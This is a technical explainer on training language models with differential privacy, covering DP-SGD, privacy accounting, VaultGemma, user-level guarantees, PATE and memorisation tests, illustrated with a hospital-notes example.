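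Genetics is also difficult because each person contributes so many measurements. Studies of a disease used to publish the frequency of hundreds of thousands of genetic variants among patients. These were only averages, but an attacker who had someone's genome could use them to work out whether that person was among the patients. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust then ended public access to such figures. Dwork and Roth describe this as a challenging problem even for differential privacy, because there are many measurements and few patients.

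### Which values of ε are acceptable?

Researchers who train neural networks often treat any ε below 10 as acceptable, as Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) note in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*. But by the standard conversion, an ε of about 10 allows an attacker to guess a hidden attribute with more than 99% accuracy.

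Official guidance hasn't settled how to choose ε. NIST published the final version of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues) in March 2025. According to *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a summary by the compliance company Captain Compliance, the guidelines warn that ε values above 10 may not offer meaningful protection, especially for people with unusual records, and describe the choice of ε as an open research question. Gary Howarth, one of the guidelines' authors, said in NIST's announcement that there is "no simple answer" to how to balance privacy with usefulness, and that organisations have to decide each time they use differential privacy.

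One objection to any fixed threshold is that ε depends partly on the quality of the mathematical analysis. Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019) point out in *That which we call private* that better analyses have sometimes lowered ε by orders of magnitude without changing how much the algorithms leaked.

For the 2020 US Census, for example, the Census Bureau announced ε = 19.61 for the data used to draw electoral districts, which seems to allow almost any attack. Terada and colleagues found that this figure is the sum of two rounded values, 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing. Combining the underlying guarantees before converting them to ε gives 17.44. More importantly, the original guarantee limits an attacker to detecting 69.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, the same limit as ε ≈ 4.25 with no δ. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the equivalent ε is 2.94. The Census data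 therefore had more protection than 19.61 suggests, though a limit of 70% is still weak.

Kulynych and colleagues tried to replace the argument over ε with a direct calculation of risk. They consider an attacker who knows the whole dataset except for one record. The attacker might want to single out that person, infer a hidden attribute or reconstruct the record. If the best guess without the model would succeed with probability $b$, they prove that the chance of success with the model is at most

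$$1 - f(b),$$

where $f(b)$ is the lowest share of members that a membership attack can miss at a false-positive rate of $b$. One curve therefore covers all three risks. With μ = 1, a guess that would be right 1% of the time could become right at most 9% of the time, and a guess that would be right half the time could reach 84%.

For state-level Census data with ε = 10.6, the standard conversion suggests that an attacker's chance of success could rise by more than 99 percentage points. An earlier, more careful method gives 73 points, and the new bound gives 52. A tighter bound also allows less noise for the same limit on risk. When Kulynych and colleagues trained a small language model to classify the sentiment of film reviews and limited the increase in risk to 15 points, using the new bound raised accuracy from 52% to 70%.

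This is an improvement, but the result depends on what the attacker could guess beforehand. A hospital that assumed an unrealistically low starting probability would make the remaining risk look smaller, as Kulynych and colleagues warn. Their worst-case figure avoids this problem by taking the largest possible increase over all starting probabilities. In SYNTHIA's interview *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, Kulynych and Jean Louis Raisaro add that even an ε of 100 often limits practical attacks well. That is evidence about known attacks, but a guarantee is meant to cover unknown ones too.

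A small ε is informative by itself, provided δ is negligible. At ε = 1, no attacker can detect more than 2.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. At ε = 8 or 10, the hospital needs the trade-off curve to know whether the guarantee is strong. A larger ε can even give better protection if its δ is smaller. Gomez and colleagues show that Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = $10^{-9}$ protects people better than Gaussian noise with ε = 6 at δ = $10^{-5}$. They recommend reporting μ instead, if it fits the curve well. Kulynych and Honkela suggest that organisations that already have a limit in mind for ε with no δ divide that limit by five to get a conservative value of μ.

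None of these numbers specifies the unit that the guarantee protects. The experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) wanted a privacy label that also listed this unit, the algorithm and its settings, how the system is deployed, and the results of practical privacy tests.

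## Training with clipped and noisy gradients

The standard way to train a model with differential privacy is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. It combines gradient clipping with random noise.

### One training step

A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, and its length is the square root of the sum of their squares. Before training, the hospital chooses a maximum length $C$, a noise multiplier $\sigma$, an expected batch size $B$ and a learning rate $\eta$. Each step then goes as follows:

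1. Pick a random batch, including each record independently with the same probability.
2. Compute a separate gradient $g_i$ for each record in the batch.
3. Clip the gradients: shorten any that is longer than $C$ to length $C$, keeping its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to each number in the sum.
6. Divide by $B$, multiply by $\eta$ and subtract the result from the parameters.

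In one line, with $z$ as the noise:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\Big(\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} g_i \cdot \min\{1,\, C/\lVert g_i\rVert\} + z\Big)$$

Suppose the model has only two parameters, $C$ and $\sigma$ are both 1, and the batch contains three notes.

| Note | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient B's | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Patient C's | (0, −0.8) | 0.8 | (0, −0.8) |
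| Ruth Adler's | (6, 8) | 10 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The clipped gradients add up to (0.9, 0.4). If the random noise is (−0.5, 0.7), the noisy sum is (0.4, 1.1). Dividing by an expected batch size of 3 gives about (0.13, 0.37), and with a learning rate of 0.1 the two parameters fall by about 0.013 and 0.037.

### Why training needs both clipping and noise

Without Ruth Adler's note, the clipped sum would have been (0.3, −0.4). The same noisy sum could still have occurred, but only if the noise had been (0.1, 1.5) instead of (−0.5, 0.7). Larger noise values are rarer, so the observed result is more likely with her note than without it, by a factor of

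$$\exp\left(\frac{0.1^2 + 1.5^2 - 0.5^2 - 0.7^2}{2}\right) = e^{0.76} \approx 2.1.$$

That is weak evidence that her note was in the batch.

If the hospital adds the same noise without clipping, her note moves the sum by a distance of 10 instead of 1, and the factor becomes about $7 \times 10^{22}$. More noise would hide this note, but an unclipped gradient has no maximum length, so no fixed amount of noise is enough for every possible note.

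If the hospital clips without adding noise, an attacker who knows the other two notes and the current parameters can compute the other two gradients and subtract them from the sum. That leaves (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction as Ruth Adler's original gradient. The attacker can then guess the text of her note, compute the gradient for each guess and see which one matches.

With clipping and noise in place, the privacy guarantee of a single step depends only on the noise multiplier. Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, prove that Gaussian noise with multiplier $\sigma$ gives μ-Gaussian differential privacy with $\mu = 1/\sigma$. This assumes that neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one record. Replacing a record can change the sum of clipped gradients by up to $2C$, so the same guarantee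 then requires twice as much noise.

### Random batches and the privacy accountant

Suppose the hospital draws batches of about 100 from its 10,000 notes, so each note has a 1% chance of being in any given batch. An attacker who sees the noisy sum doesn't know whether Ruth Adler's note was drawn. Even if it is in the dataset, 99% of the time the sum comes from a batch without it. The factor of 2.1 therefore shrinks to

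$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 2.1 \approx 1.01.$$

Researchers call this effect privacy amplification by sampling. It works only if the attacker can't find out which records were in which batch.

The logarithm of this factor is the privacy loss of the step. It varies with the noise and is sometimes negative, because the noise can produce a result that is less likely with the note than without it. Adding up the worst case for every step would therefore greatly overstate the total. A privacy accountant is software that calculates the probability distribution of the loss in one step, then combines it with itself once for each further step to get the distribution of the total loss. For any chosen ε, it then calculates δ, which is at most the probability that the total loss exceeds ε.

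The privacy guarantee depends on how well the accountant describes the privacy loss and on whether training draws its batches by the method used in the calculation. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 10,000 steps, a single pass over the data, a noise multiplier of 0.5 and δ = $10^{-6}$. An accountant that tracks the whole distribution of privacy loss gives an ε below 1.96, while an older method that tracks only summary measures gives a bound of 3.43 for the same training.

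If the software instead shuffles the records and cuts them into equal batches, as most training software does, the true ε is more than 10.99. Each record then appears in exactly one batch per pass, so evidence that Ruth Adler's note wasn't in the other batches is also evidence that it was in the remaining one. With independent sampling, the other batches reveal nothing about whether the note was in that one. Many researchers have trained on shuffled data but reported the ε for independent sampling. Abadi and colleagues wrote in 2016 that they shuffled for efficiency and assumed independent sampling to simplify the analysis.

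Mistakes like this are hard to notice. *JAX-Privacy* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026), which describes Google's software library for private training, warns that a flawed implementation often works "too well". The model trains smoothly and becomes more accurate because the protection is weaker than it should be.

### How much noise went into VaultGemma

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, from scratch with DP-SGD. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), training ran for 100,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 0.614 and an expected batch size of 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. The privacy guarantee for each sequence is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$.

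Measured in units of the maximum gradient length $C$, the noise in each parameter's averaged gradient has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{0.614}{517{,}989} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-6},$$

or about 1.2 in a million. The noise in different parameters is independent, so the total length grows with the square root of the number of parameters:

$$1.2 \times 10^{-6} \times \sqrt{10^9} \approx 0.04.$$

The average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 1. It is usually much shorter because gradients from different sequences partly cancel out, but with a noise length of only 0.04, it can still provide a useful signal.

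This is only possible because the batch is so large. The amount of noise in the sum is the same however many gradients the sum contains, so dividing by a larger batch size leaves less noise in the average. With the same noise multiplier, smaller batches would give:

| Expected batch size | Noise per parameter | Total length of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.0012 | 38 |
| 8,192 | 0.000075 | 2.4 |
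| 517,989 | 0.0000012 | 0.04 |

The comparison slightly exaggerates the benefit. Each sequence is less likely to be selected for a smaller batch, so Google could have reached the same ε with a somewhat smaller noise multiplier. But the privacy loss rises steeply once the multiplier falls much below 1, so this would reduce the difference only a little. A noise length of 38 also wouldn't make training impossible, since the noise spreads over a billion directions and very little of it opposes the gradient. The noise does harm mostly by causing random movement in the other directions.

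VaultGemma's guarantee depended heavily on random sampling. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, enough for about 12.7 billion sequences, so each sequence had roughly a 1 in 24,500 chance of being in any one batch and was used about four times in total. If an attacker knew which four batches contained a particular sequence, μ would be $\sqrt{4}/0.614 \approx 3.3$, which corresponds to an ε of about 25 instead of 2 at the same δ.

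Independent sampling produces batches of varying size, which is inconvenient for hardware designed for a fixed batch size. To train VaultGemma, Google used a method from *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) that pads small batches with dummy records and truncates large ones. Each of the 2,048 chips processed four sequences at a time, 64 times per step, so a step could hold up to 524,288 sequences. The expected batch size is almost nine standard deviations below this limit, so truncation would almost never be needed.

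### Making clipping faster

Ordinary training needs only the sum of the gradients in a batch, and hardware can compute that sum without storing the individual gradients. DP-SGD has to compute the length of each one. For a model with a billion parameters, a single gradient takes 4 gigabytes at standard precision, so storing 100 of them would take 400 gigabytes.

Fast gradient clipping avoids storing every record's gradient at once. It computes the length of each record's gradient one layer at a time, then multiplies that record's loss by $\min\{1, C/\text{length}\}$, where $C$ is the clipping threshold. A second pass computes the gradient of the sum of the rescaled losses, which equals the sum of the clipped gradients.

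Ghost clipping goes further and finds the lengths without computing the individual gradients at all. In a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, a record's gradient is $A^\top G$. Here $A$ holds the layer's input for each token, and $G$ holds the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output for each token. The squared length is

$$\lVert A^\top G\rVert^2 = \sum_{s,t} (AA^\top)_{st}\,(GG^\top)_{st},$$

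where $s$ and $t$ run over the tokens in the record. The software therefore needs two tables whose size depends on the length of the text instead of the size of the layer. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 8,192 outputs, each table is 16 times smaller than the gradient if the text has 1,024 tokens. At 4,096 tokens they are the same size, and the advantage is gone.

Patients' full histories can easily be that long. In *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the gradient's length by multiplying its two factors by a narrow random matrix. For a layer of this size and 4,096-token texts, the method reduced peak memory by 39%. The extra memory for clipping fell by 99%, and most of the remaining memory holds inputs that training has to store anyway.

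An estimate that is too low lets a gradient exceed the limit, so the privacy accounting has to allow for this. In one experiment with ε = 0.7, this raised the required noise multiplier only from 4.07 to 4.35. When Ullah and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B at ε = 2 and ε = 9, the results were about as good as with exact clipping.

McKenna and colleagues chose a simpler approach for JAX-Privacy, which computes individual gradients in small groups whose size users can set. They argue that ghost clipping requires special code for each type of layer and that verifying this code takes considerable expertise. On one consumer graphics card, JAX-Privacy trained transformers (the type of network behind most language models) at 62% to 75% of their ordinary speed. Opacus, a widely used library for the PyTorch framework, reached about 64% of PyTorch's ordinary speed on the two smaller transformers.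 Both libraries slowed the training of image models much more.

Fast methods can also miscalculate gradient lengths for some models. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) notes that they typically add up the squared lengths of a gradient's parts to get its squared length. This fails if a model uses the same matrix twice, as VaultGemma does for input and output tokens. If the two uses contribute equal gradients in the same direction, the true length for that matrix is about 1.4 times the calculated one, so clipping can leave a gradient longer than the limit used in the privacy accounting.

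### Noise that cancels over time

A model's parameters depend on the sum of all the gradients so far. DP-SGD adds fresh noise at each step, so noise builds up in this sum. After 10,000 steps, the accumulated noise is typically 100 times as large as the noise in one step.

A training method can reduce this by subtracting part of the previous step's noise from the current one. If $z_t$ is the fresh noise at step $t$, the software adds $z_t - \lambda z_{t-1}$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Most of the earlier noise then cancels in the running sum, which after $n$ steps contains

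$$z_n + (1-\lambda)\sum_{t<n} z_t.$$

An attacker who knows the method can undo the correlation between the noise at different steps, and a record's gradient then reappears in later steps at strengths $\lambda, \lambda^2, \lambda^3, \ldots$. The fresh noise therefore has to be larger by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}$. With $\lambda = 0.99$ and 10,000 steps, that factor is about 7, but the total error in the running sum still falls from 100 to about 10. Cancelling all of the previous noise would require about 100 times as much fresh noise, which would bring the error back to 100.

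Matrix mechanisms extend this idea by letting each step reuse noise from many earlier steps, in amounts set by a table of weights. Researchers also call them DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader) when they apply them to training. In a 40-step example from Pillutla and colleagues, the average error in individual gradients was 1.70 with correlated noise and 1.10 with independent noise, but correlated noise reduced the error in the running sums from 6.02 to 2.34.

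The calculation for $\lambda = 0.99$ assumes that each record is used once and that nobody hides which batch it was in. Correlated noise is therefore most useful when an organisation can't choose its batches at random. This is common in federated learning, because phones take part only when they are available. Google has used such mechanisms to train models for its Gboard keyboard. The benefit shrinks with more passes over the data. For large batches, many passes and a strict guarantee, Pillutla and colleagues expect little or no improvement over well-implemented DP-SGD.

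Storing old noise takes memory, because each set of noise values is as large as the model. *DP-λCGD* (Kalinin, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in the one-step version by saving the state of the random number generator and regenerating the previous noise when needed. Regenerating the noise added less than 2% to the running time for the larger models tested. The method classified images more accurately than DP-SGD at every privacy level tested, down to ε = 0.25, even though DP-SGD had a stronger sampling scheme.

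### Private fine-tuning

The hospital will probably start from an existing model, so it needs DP-SGD only for the fine-tuning. It can also train fewer parameters by using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix and learns a correction to it, formed by multiplying two much smaller matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. With 256 times fewer parameters, the length of the noise vector falls by a factor of 16, and the software has far less to compute and store for each record.

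Training fewer parameters doesn't necessarily make the model better. Du, Liu and Cao (2025), in *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, compared several methods on two sizes of GPT-2 and found that training all the parameters gave the best balance between privacy and quality. LoRA also did well. Prefix-tuning, which learns a few artificial inputs for each layer, did very badly with noise, and did worse on the larger model. Du and colleagues suggest this is because the model's behaviour depends heavily on those few learned values. The main reason to choose LoRA is therefore that it needs less hardware.

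Private fine-tuning can reduce accuracy only slightly on simple tasks. Ullah and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B to sort BBC news articles by topic. With LoRA, accuracy was 96.5% without privacy, 96.3% at ε = 9 and 93.1% at ε = 2. When they trained all the parameters at ε = 0.7, accuracy dropped to 67%. Sorting news by topic is much easier than diagnosing patients, so the hospital shouldn't expect losses as small as those with LoRA here.

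The noise also made attacks much less successful. Du and colleagues found that membership inference reached an AUC of 0.98 after full fine-tuning without differential privacy. With differential privacy, the AUC fell to about 0.58 for every method, and a stricter ε made little further difference. They also planted about 90 copies of a secret code in the training data, 0.25% of the records. Even at ε = 50, the model was much less likely to reveal the code. At that ε, a guarantee for single records gives practically no protection to 90 copies, so the reduction came from how the noise happened to affect these models.

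Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. If a model memorised someone's address during earlier training, fine-tuning it on hospital notes with DP-SGD doesn't remove the address.

Choosing the settings can also leak information. If the hospital tries ten learning rates on the notes and keeps the best model, all ten runs count towards the privacy loss. Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, used a second neural network to adjust the clipping limits and the noise during training on text generated from 101,766 hospital records. They report better models at the same ε. But the second network uses the lengths of individual gradients and the batch loss before any noise is added, while their privacy formula covers only the noisy gradients, so the real ε could be higher than reported.

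### Training on people's preferences

Companies often fine-tune chatbots on human preferences. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. If the prompts come from real conversations, these comparisons can be as sensitive as medical notes, and the choices can reveal something about the person who made them.

To train a chatbot on human preferences, developers usually first train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, then use reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly. DP-SGD can train the reward model by treating each comparison (the prompt, both answers and the choice) as one record. Using the private reward model on public prompts causes no further privacy loss, because this is post-processing. If the second stage uses private prompts, it needs DP-SGD too. Each person then gets the guarantee of the stage that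 used their data, unless both stages used it, in which case the privacy losses add up.

Wu, Inan and colleagues developed a private version of this process in 2023 and tested it on tasks such as writing summaries that people prefer. Reinforcement learning software often rescales the rewards using the average of the whole batch, so each record affects the gradients of all the others, and clipping each gradient separately no longer limits a record's total influence. Direct preference optimisation, a newer method that skips the reward model, computes a separate loss for each comparison, so it works with ordinary DP-SGD.

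If only the choices are sensitive, the hospital could use randomised response instead, as in the drug survey. At ε = 1.1, it would reverse a random quarter of the choices. This is simple and works with any training method, but it leaves the prompts and answers unprotected.

### PATE: adding noise to votes

PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles), which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016, adds noise to models' predictions instead of their gradients. The hospital would divide its patients into, say, 100 groups and train a separate "teacher" model on each group's notes. Each teacher would then vote on a diagnosis for public case descriptions that don't include one.

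Suppose 70 teachers vote for pneumonia, 20 for heart failure and 10 for asthma. The software adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each total and announces only the winner, which will almost certainly still be pneumonia. All of Ruth Adler's notes went to the same teacher, so removing them could change at most one vote. The hospital uses the winning diagnoses as labels to train a "student" model, and releases only the student. The teachers themselves have no privacy protection, so the hospital has to keep them secret.

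Each question put to the teachers uses up some privacy. Moving one vote changes two totals by 1 each, so μ is $\sqrt{2}/10 \approx 0.14$ for one question, about 1.4 for 100 questions and 4.5 for 1,000. More teachers would allow more noise, but each would have fewer notes to learn from. A more detailed analysis can lower the calculated privacy loss when the teachers strongly agree, since one vote then hardly affects the outcome. In the original experiments, 250 teachers labelled 100 images of handwritten digits. The student reached 98.0% accuracy with ε = 2.04, compared with 99.2% for a model trained without privacy.

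PATE needs no clipping, works with any kind of model, and protects whole patients if the hospital keeps each patient's notes in one group. But it needs suitable public cases and enough private data to train many teachers. It works best for questions with few possible answers, such as which of ten diagnoses fits a case. To write a discharge note, the teachers would have to vote on every token, and a few hundred tokens could use up the whole privacy budget. DP-SGD incurs privacy loss only during training, so the finished model can generate any amount of text without using more of the budget.

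## Which records and people a guarantee covers

DP-SGD limits the influence of each item whose gradient the software clips. If the hospital clips one gradient per note, then ε and δ apply to a single note, however many notes the patient has. The privacy unit is the amount of data by which neighbouring datasets differ, and two guarantees with the same ε can offer very different protection if their units differ.

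### Sequences, documents and people

Language models train on sequences of limited length, so training software splits long documents into several sequences and often packs short ones into a single sequence. A sequence-level guarantee limits the effect that removing one of these sequences can have on the trained model. A document-level guarantee does the same for a whole document, such as a discharge note. A user-level guarantee does so for everything contributed by one user, who in a hospital is the patient.

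Suppose Ruth Adler has ten notes, each filling two sequences, and the hospital trains with ε = 0.5 and a negligible δ.

| Privacy unit | ε for one note | ε for all ten notes | Highest certainty that her notes were used, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 1 | 10 | 99.995% |
| Note | 0.5 | 5 | 99.3% |
| Patient | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% |

If her diagnosis appeared in only one sequence, ε = 0.5 would cover it in all three cases. But doctors repeat a diagnosis in note after note, so people with long illnesses get the least protection from a guarantee that covers a single sequence or note. The number of records per person can vary enormously. In the Enron emails used for training in *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the median sender wrote two emails and the most prolific wrote 5,049.

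*How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) recommends protecting whole users, or larger units, whenever possible. A larger unit could be a hospital, if several hospitals contribute data and each wants protection for its patients as a group. A unit smaller than a user could be everything that person wrote in one month. Even a user-level guarantee depends on the identifiers in the data. If the hospital has registered Ruth Adler twice under different patient numbers, the software will treat her as two people.

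### Two tests of VaultGemma

Google's guarantee for VaultGemma (ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$) covers sequences of 1,024 tokens. Google sampled some documents more than once, usually fewer than three times but up to seven. According to the VaultGemma technical report, each resulting copy of a sequence is a separate unit under the guarantee.

To test for memorisation, Google took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and compared its output with the next 50. It found no exact copies and none within an edit distance of 10%. If the samples were independent, the true memorisation rate for text of this kind is probably below three in a million. The earlier Gemma models, trained without differential privacy, had all shown some memorisation.

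*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) ran a similar test on text that a model was much more likely to have memorised. It used 14,460 100-token sequences from the Pile, a large public collection of training text. Each sequence occurred at least five times in the Pile, and its first half had only one continuation there. The test excluded sequences whose second half merely repeated itself or copied the first.

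| Model | Exact copy, one try | Within 10% edit distance, one try | Exact copy, best of five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | – |

When the researchers required 75 matching tokens instead of 50, VaultGemma still reproduced 4.3% of the sequences.

### Why both results fit the guarantee

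Suppose Google sampled a document seven times, so that one of its sequences appears in the training data as seven units. For all seven together, ε is 14. Adding up the δ terms exactly gives

$$\delta_7 = 1.1 \times 10^{-10} \times \frac{e^{14}-1}{e^{2}-1} \approx 0.00002.$$

Since $e^{14}$ is about 1.2 million, an output with a one-in-a-million chance without the seven copies could become almost certain with them. For a single copy, the factor is only $e^2$, or about 7.

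Even seven copies probably wouldn't explain the most striking example, in which VaultGemma was given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of 40 effectively random characters, and produced the second half. The chance of guessing those 20 characters is about $10^{-24}$. The seven-copy guarantee would limit the chance of this output to about 0.00002, nearly all of it from δ, because multiplying $10^{-24}$ by 1.2 million still leaves almost nothing. But with only 13 copies, the formula gives a δ above 1, so the guarantee no longer limits the chance at all. A text that occurs in five documents could fill 35 sequences if Google sampled each document seven times.

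The two measurements are also compatible if sequences like those in the second test were very rare in Google's sample. If the million samples had included 100 of them, a rate of 7.6% would have produced about eight exact copies.

Google's announcement of *VaultGemma* explains that the model has essentially not learned a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally provide one that appears in many. It adds that user-level privacy would be a better choice where data clearly belong to particular users. The product page is easier to misread. It says the training is meant "to prevent memorization and leaking of training data examples", which is accurate only if "example" is understood to mean one sequence.

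In the later study, Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they couldn't check whether or how often each sequence occurred there. They also tested no comparable unseen text, so some of the matches may be passages that a model could predict without memorising them. The benchmark's description, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, calls its sequences "somewhat easy-to-extract", because its creators chose text that another model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, could already reproduce. The 7.6% is therefore not an estimate for ordinary training text.

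It is also uncertain how much of the reduction came from differential privacy. Gemma 2 2B has a similar training recipe to VaultGemma but is at least twice as large, and larger models tend to memorise more. Llama 3.2 1B is about the same size, but Meta trained it on different data. VaultGemma is also worse at predicting text in general, which would lower its score on predictable passages even if it had memorised just as much.

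Diwan and colleagues also tried 200 prompts such as "Email address of Mark is", using ten common first names. In two cases, they confirmed by web search that the output matched a real person. One output gave a council employee's full name, employer and the employer's web address. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove memorisation, since they couldn't check whether these details were in the training data.

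### How to protect everything a user contributed

To get a user-level guarantee, the hospital would usually first cap the number of notes per patient, say at ten. It could then use ordinary DP-SGD, which draws individual notes and clips each note's gradient, and add enough noise to hide all ten of a patient's notes. Or it could draw patients at random, average the gradients of each patient's notes and clip each patient's average.

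With the first method, Ruth Adler's ten notes could shift the sum of gradients by up to ten times the clipping limit, but only if all ten were in the same batch. If each note has a 1% chance of selection, only 0.4% of batches contain two or more of her notes. The general formula for groups doesn't account for this. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) introduced an accountant that calculates ε from how many of a user's records are likely to be in each batch. With the noise and δ held fixed, this ε grew almost in proportion to the number of records per user, whereas the general formula's ε grew exponentially and sometimes became too large to compute.

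With the second method, a patient can never shift the sum by more than the clipping limit, however many notes the average includes. If the notes are varied, their gradients point in different directions and partly cancel, so the average is shorter. The hospital can then set a lower clipping limit and add less noise. This is why the second method generally works better when each user's records are diverse, as Charles and colleagues found.

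A low cap discards data, while a high cap requires more noise under the first method. Chua and colleagues measured this tradeoff by fine-tuning a small GPT-2 model on the Enron emails, with each sender as one unit. The table gives their results for the first method as perplexity, where lower is better. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

| Emails kept per sender | No noise | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
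|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.00 | 30.13 | 35.67 |
| 5 | 19.88 | 28.74 | 34.26 |
| 10 | 19.53 | 28.51 | 35.23 |

Noise raised perplexity more than discarding emails did. Without noise, cutting the cap from ten emails per sender to two raised perplexity by 3.5 points. With the cap at ten, training at ε = 8 raised it by 9 points. At ε = 1, keeping five emails worked better than keeping ten, because the extra noise hurt more than the extra data helped. Keeping each sender's longest ten emails instead of a random ten lowered perplexity slightly, from 28.51 to 28.23 at ε = 8.

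After tuning, the second method was only slightly better, with a perplexity of 28.32 at ε = 8 and 33.36 at ε = 1, compared with 28.51 and 33.50 for the first. It can pick different emails from the same sender at each step, so it doesn't have to discard any permanently, but it may require changes to the data-loading software.

Training several models to find the best cap takes a lot of computation. Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, recommend setting the cap to the median number of records per user when using the first method. They fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters on news articles and on posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow. With either method, the fine-tuned model performed better than the one they started from. However, they used shuffled batches in their experiments but calculated ε as if the batches had been drawn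 independently, so the true ε may be higher.

A user-level guarantee also leaves the hospital with fewer units to hide each patient among, because all of a patient's notes count as one unit. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that private fine-tuning of a language model typically needs at least tens of thousands of units. The hospital's 10,000 notes come from fewer than 10,000 patients, so it would probably need more patients to train a useful model with a strong patient-level guarantee. By the same estimate, a guarantee for whole hospitals would typically need data from at least tens of thousands of hospitals.

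### Records that concern several people

A user-level guarantee did little to protect Ruth Adler from what her colleagues wrote about her. Similarly, a patient-level guarantee for Ruth doesn't cover a note about her mother that mentions Ruth's HIV.

*It's My Data Too* (2025) points out that research on user-level privacy usually assigns each record to one person, such as an email's sender, although the text may be just as sensitive for the recipients. The paper proposes a multi-attribution model, in which a record can belong to several people and removing one person removes all of their records, including shared ones.

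This makes training harder because one record can count towards several people's averages. If the hospital averaged the gradients of each person's notes, the mother's note would count towards both her average and Ruth's. Removing Ruth would then change the mother's average too, so clipping each average separately would no longer limit Ruth's total influence. The software has to select records so that each person appears in at most a fixed number. If the limit is two and Ruth appears in five emails, it must drop at least three, even if her correspondents are well below their own limits.

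The hospital would also have to know whom each note mentions. Ponomareva and colleagues conclude that true person-level privacy is essentially never achievable in practice, because every record would need a unique, stable identifier for each real person associated with it.

### Is a model private if its pretraining wasn't?

The hospital's guarantee also doesn't cover the web text that someone else used to train the original model. Starting from such a model is still the usual approach, and *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that researchers have privately fine-tuned language models this way with only modest losses in quality. Pretraining can greatly improve accuracy. On ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, the best private model without pretraining reached about 39% accuracy at ε = 8, while a model pretrained on 4 billion web images reached 86.8% at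 ε = 1.

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) argue in *Position*, the source of these figures, that calling such a model "privacy-preserving" can mislead people. They start by observing that much of the personal information on the web was never meant for this use. Some people publish a phone number so that readers of a particular document can contact them. Others, such as the participants in a private chat whose transcript ended up in GPT-2's training data, did not publish the information themselves.

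Tramèr and colleagues argue that training a model on online information can cause harm beyond any caused by putting it online, because the model can spread it far beyond its original setting. They compare this to doxing, in which someone does harm by collecting scattered personal details and making them easy to find, even if those details were already public.

A model can memorise personal information before private fine-tuning and retain it afterwards. Tramèr and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on customers' messages with a privacy guarantee of ε = 0.1. A customer, Peter W., types the start of a sentence about his phone number, and the model completes it correctly. The company can truthfully reply that its guarantee held, because the number came from a document he had submitted to the government years earlier. Peter W. is a real person, and GPT-2 had memorised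 his number.

Experiments by Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, suggest that fine-tuning overwrites few of the passages a model memorised in pretraining. After private fine-tuning, their models usually still reproduced more than 460 of the pretraining passages they tracked. Prefix-tuning reduced the number the most, to around 430 at ε = 0.1.

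The conclusion then depends on what people understand by "private". Tramèr and colleagues think most people would expect the promise to cover anything the model reveals about them. They also think leaks would damage trust in differential privacy, even where organisations apply it to all their data, as in a census. They doubt it would be enough for companies to explain the guarantee better, since people already struggle to understand differential privacy without having to distinguish two classes of data.

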